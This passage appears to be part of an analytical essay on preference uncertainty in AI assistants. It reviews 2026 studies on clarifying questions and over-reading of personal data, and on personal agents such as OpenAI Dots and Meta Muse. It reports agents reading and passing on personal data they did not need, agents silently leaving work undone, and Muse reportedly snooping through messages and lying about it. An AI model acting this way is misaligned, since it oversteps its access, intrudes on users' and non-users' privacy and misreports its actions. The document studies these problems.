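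This gives an assistant like Rob a reason to look through Alice's records even when she is willing to say what she wants. Her past purchases may reveal things she can't put into words, and reading them takes none of her time. But the assistant may not need much data. Two lottery choices did about as well as a person's own instructions, and the other eleven added only about three percentage points. Lotteries are simple, though, and learning how somebody likes her letters written would surely take more examples.

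People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56% picked the better agent, which was not significantly better than chance. Alice might therefore refuse access that would help her, or grant access that adds nothing. This is a weak argument for a developer to decide on her behalf, because the average gain is three percentage points and she may care about more than accuracy when she decides who can see her records.

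When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different answers, an agent that had both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang think the companies' training methods may explain the difference. An ideal Rob would weigh each kind of evidence by how reliable it was for that person, but here the weight seems to depend partly on which company made the model.

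### Asking too little, and asking badly

In both interview experiments, the researchers told the model to ask questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that, without such an instruction, models often guess at one interpretation of an ambiguous request and confidently give a wrong answer. When told to ask, the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

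An agent can be more or less open about guessing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes agents that state an assumption and carry on from agents that show no sign of having noticed the ambiguity. Alice can read a stated assumption in a moment and correct it afterwards, which works well for a report but badly if the agent has already booked a non-refundable hotel.

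*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for running software systems. When an agent stopped without acting, it almost never refused outright, but either asked a question or silently left the work undone. How often it asked depended heavily on the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, asked about three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex program as in a program called OpenCode. The paper conjectures that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a specific tool for it. The model's uncertainty was presumably the same in both programs, so a developer can change how often an agent asks without changing what it is unsure about.

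Agents that ask for clarification can also ask for too much or too little. *LHAW* (2026) tests agents on long tasks with information removed, and uses a language model to look for faults in the questions they ask a simulated user. It reports that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. Google's Gemini models were the most likely to ask for too little, doing so in 31% of such runs. Across all the models, agents asked for too little in 26% of such runs, and in 48% of those where the task failed. These percentages exclude runs in which an agent asked nothing, so they understate how often agents guess.

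Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that on software tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. The extra answers added irrelevant or unusable material to the text the model was working from. Good's theorem rules out such a decline for an ideal agent, which can ignore what it learns. Language models evidently can't always do so, which gives developers a reason to limit questions even if users don't mind answering them.

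Training can improve the habit. Li, Wu and Meng reward a model for a question according to how much the user's reply helps a fixed reference model to find the right answer:

$$\log_2 P(\text{right answer}\mid \text{request, reply}) - \log_2 P(\text{right answer}\mid \text{request}).$$

If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the question earns 2 bits, using bits only for illustration. A question earns nothing if the reply doesn't help, so this reward is closer to the value of information than a reward for reducing uncertainty in general would be. Another part of the reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous. But the trained model doesn't calculate any of this when it talks to Alice. Training has only made it more likely to ask the kinds of questions that earned reward.

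Such training can make an agent ask too often. An agent trained by a different method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test. It chose correctly between asking and answering on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear together. It must therefore have done worse on the clear ones, asking needlessly about more than 16% of them. Its overall accuracy was still the highest of the methods compared. An agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score on vague instructions, so the share of vague instructions that an agent asks about is a poor measure of its judgement.

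When a request is vague, assistants usually seem to err by asking too little. Some models ask too much, and prompts or training that push a model towards asking can also cause this. Many of these tests rely on simulated users, and OpenAI has since released newer models than the ones named here. The results count against a general worry that assistants will pester people, but they are weak evidence about preference uncertainty, because these agents often guess where Rob would calculate that a question was worth asking.

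### Reading more than a task needs

An agent that rarely asks questions may still read a lot of data. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks with invented personal records. Each task had a clear instruction, and the agent could complete it without reading anything unnecessary. In one task, the agent needed two blood-sugar results. It could request only those or the patient's whole record, which also included a national identity number and a home address. In another, the user asked for a scholarship report in one file, but a spreadsheet with the same name also contained details of psychiatric treatment.

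All ten agents read personal data they didn't need. The table covers five of them. The last column shows the results after the researchers added an instruction to protect privacy, which they tested on only some of the agents.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks in which it read unneeded personal data | The same, with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 7% | |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% | 12% |
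| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 29% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 52% | |

The tasks deliberately put tempting data within reach, so these percentages don't measure how often agents over-read in ordinary use. But because the instructions were clear, uncertainty about what the user wanted can explain little of the over-reading. Most of it must come from how the agents go about completing a task.

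Among the ten agents, those that completed more tasks also tended to read more unneeded data (rank correlation 0.82). But good performance doesn't require reading more of it. GPT-5.1 completed almost exactly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and read unneeded data less than half as often.

An agent might request more data than it needs to avoid having to ask again. Suppose it is 90% sure that two fields of a record will be enough. Requesting those two takes 1.1 requests on average, because one time in ten the agent has to go back for more, while requesting the whole record always takes one. If reading the extra fields carries no penalty, the agent does better to request everything, but a penalty worth more than a tenth of a request would reverse this. Language models don't do this calculation, but training that rewards them for finishing tasks could produce the same habit. The uncertainty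 here is about what the task requires, so an agent with a completely fixed goal would have it too.

Zhang and colleagues also count data as unneeded if it would only confirm an answer the agent already has. By Good's theorem, an agent should read such data when reading is free, since it might reveal an error. Some of what Zhang and colleagues measured may therefore be ordinary double-checking, which Alice might welcome for her tax return but object to in her medical file.

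Warnings and instructions only partly help. Every agent that received the privacy instruction still did more than half as much unneeded reading as it did without it. GPT-5.1's reasoning mentioned confidentiality warnings, but it retrieved the material anyway. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting limits on an agent's access before it starts, for example with a database that returns only the fields a task needs.

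Agents also pass on too much. According to *ToolMinimize* (2026), agents included an average of 5.88 sensitive items each time they called another program, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. Medical details appeared even in requests about travel and money. The amount was nearly the same for all four models tested, which suggests that the cause is how such agents generally work. These figures cover only what agents send, though, and an agent may have had a good reason to read information that it then passed on unnecessarily.

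### What personal agents can reach

How much personal data an assistant can read depends on the product's design. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents that work across whatever apps the user connects. Users can set their own rules, and a separate check runs before a Dot acts. Since December, Dots have also been able to log in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login and the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

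One approval can therefore let an agent read a lot of data later. If Alice lets a Dot log in to her pharmacy's website to reorder a prescription, the login may also give it access to five years of earlier prescriptions, which she hasn't necessarily agreed to let it read. In the off-switch game, Alice decided on a single action that Rob proposed. When she approves a login, by contrast, she grants access before she knows what the agent will read.

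It is hard to limit an agent's access in advance to the data a task needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a request in ordinary language doesn't specify which data it requires. Often nobody knows this until the agent has started, so designers tend to have to choose between granting broad access and interrupting the user with permission requests. Reading the data then becomes easier than asking, as it did when only Rob's questions carried a penalty.

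TechRadar's *Meta Muse AI caught snooping through messages without permission* reports that Meta's agent, Muse, went through a writer's texts without consent and then lied about what it was doing. Even if the report is right, one incident doesn't show whether the agent was looking for the writer's preferences, trying to finish a task, or using access the product gave it by default.

In *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, Walsh (2026) criticizes Muse's design more directly, claiming that the agent builds profiles of people's relationships and updates them every hour. These claims need better evidence than a critic's post. If they are accurate, Muse profiles people on a schedule, whether or not a decision for the user depends on it, whereas Rob would collect such facts only if he expected to use them.

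Profiles of this kind also include people who never agreed to be included. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) warns that Muse's memory could hold information about its users' friends, family and contacts. Like the driver whom the self-driving car tested, these people are not the ones the agent serves, so their privacy counts only as far as the user or the designers care about it.

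### Looking for the effect of preference uncertainty

Preference uncertainty may become a larger cause of intrusive information gathering as designers build agents that act without waiting for a request. Unlike an agent that only carries out instructions, one that decides for itself when to interrupt Alice needs to know how her day is going. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a personal agent that monitors its user's work, messages and health. In one short period it detects a critical warning at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because she hasn't moved for hours. The agent has to judge which of these matters most to her now, and whether to mention any of them.

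Ferreira's agent would continuously estimate its user's condition and track how uncertain each estimate was. It would be much more like Rob than today's language models are. Because the user's condition keeps changing, the agent would never finish learning about it. Ferreira would have the agent act only under a standing authorisation that the user can revoke, and warns that without one its constant presence could become surveillance. The proposal is theoretical, and Ferreira reports no measurements.

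Researchers could measure this effect with existing methods. *Et Tu, Brute?* gives each invented user an inbox of ten emails whose subject lines reveal nothing about the traits being studied, so an agent must open the emails to learn about the user. Researchers could give agents with this inbox two versions of the same errand, one that states every relevant preference and one that omits them. PrivacyPeek's results suggest that agents would open some unneeded emails even in the first version. Any increase in the second would be due to the missing preferences. Giving half the agents an easy way to ask the user would then show whether agents read the emails because they had no better way to find out what the user wanted.
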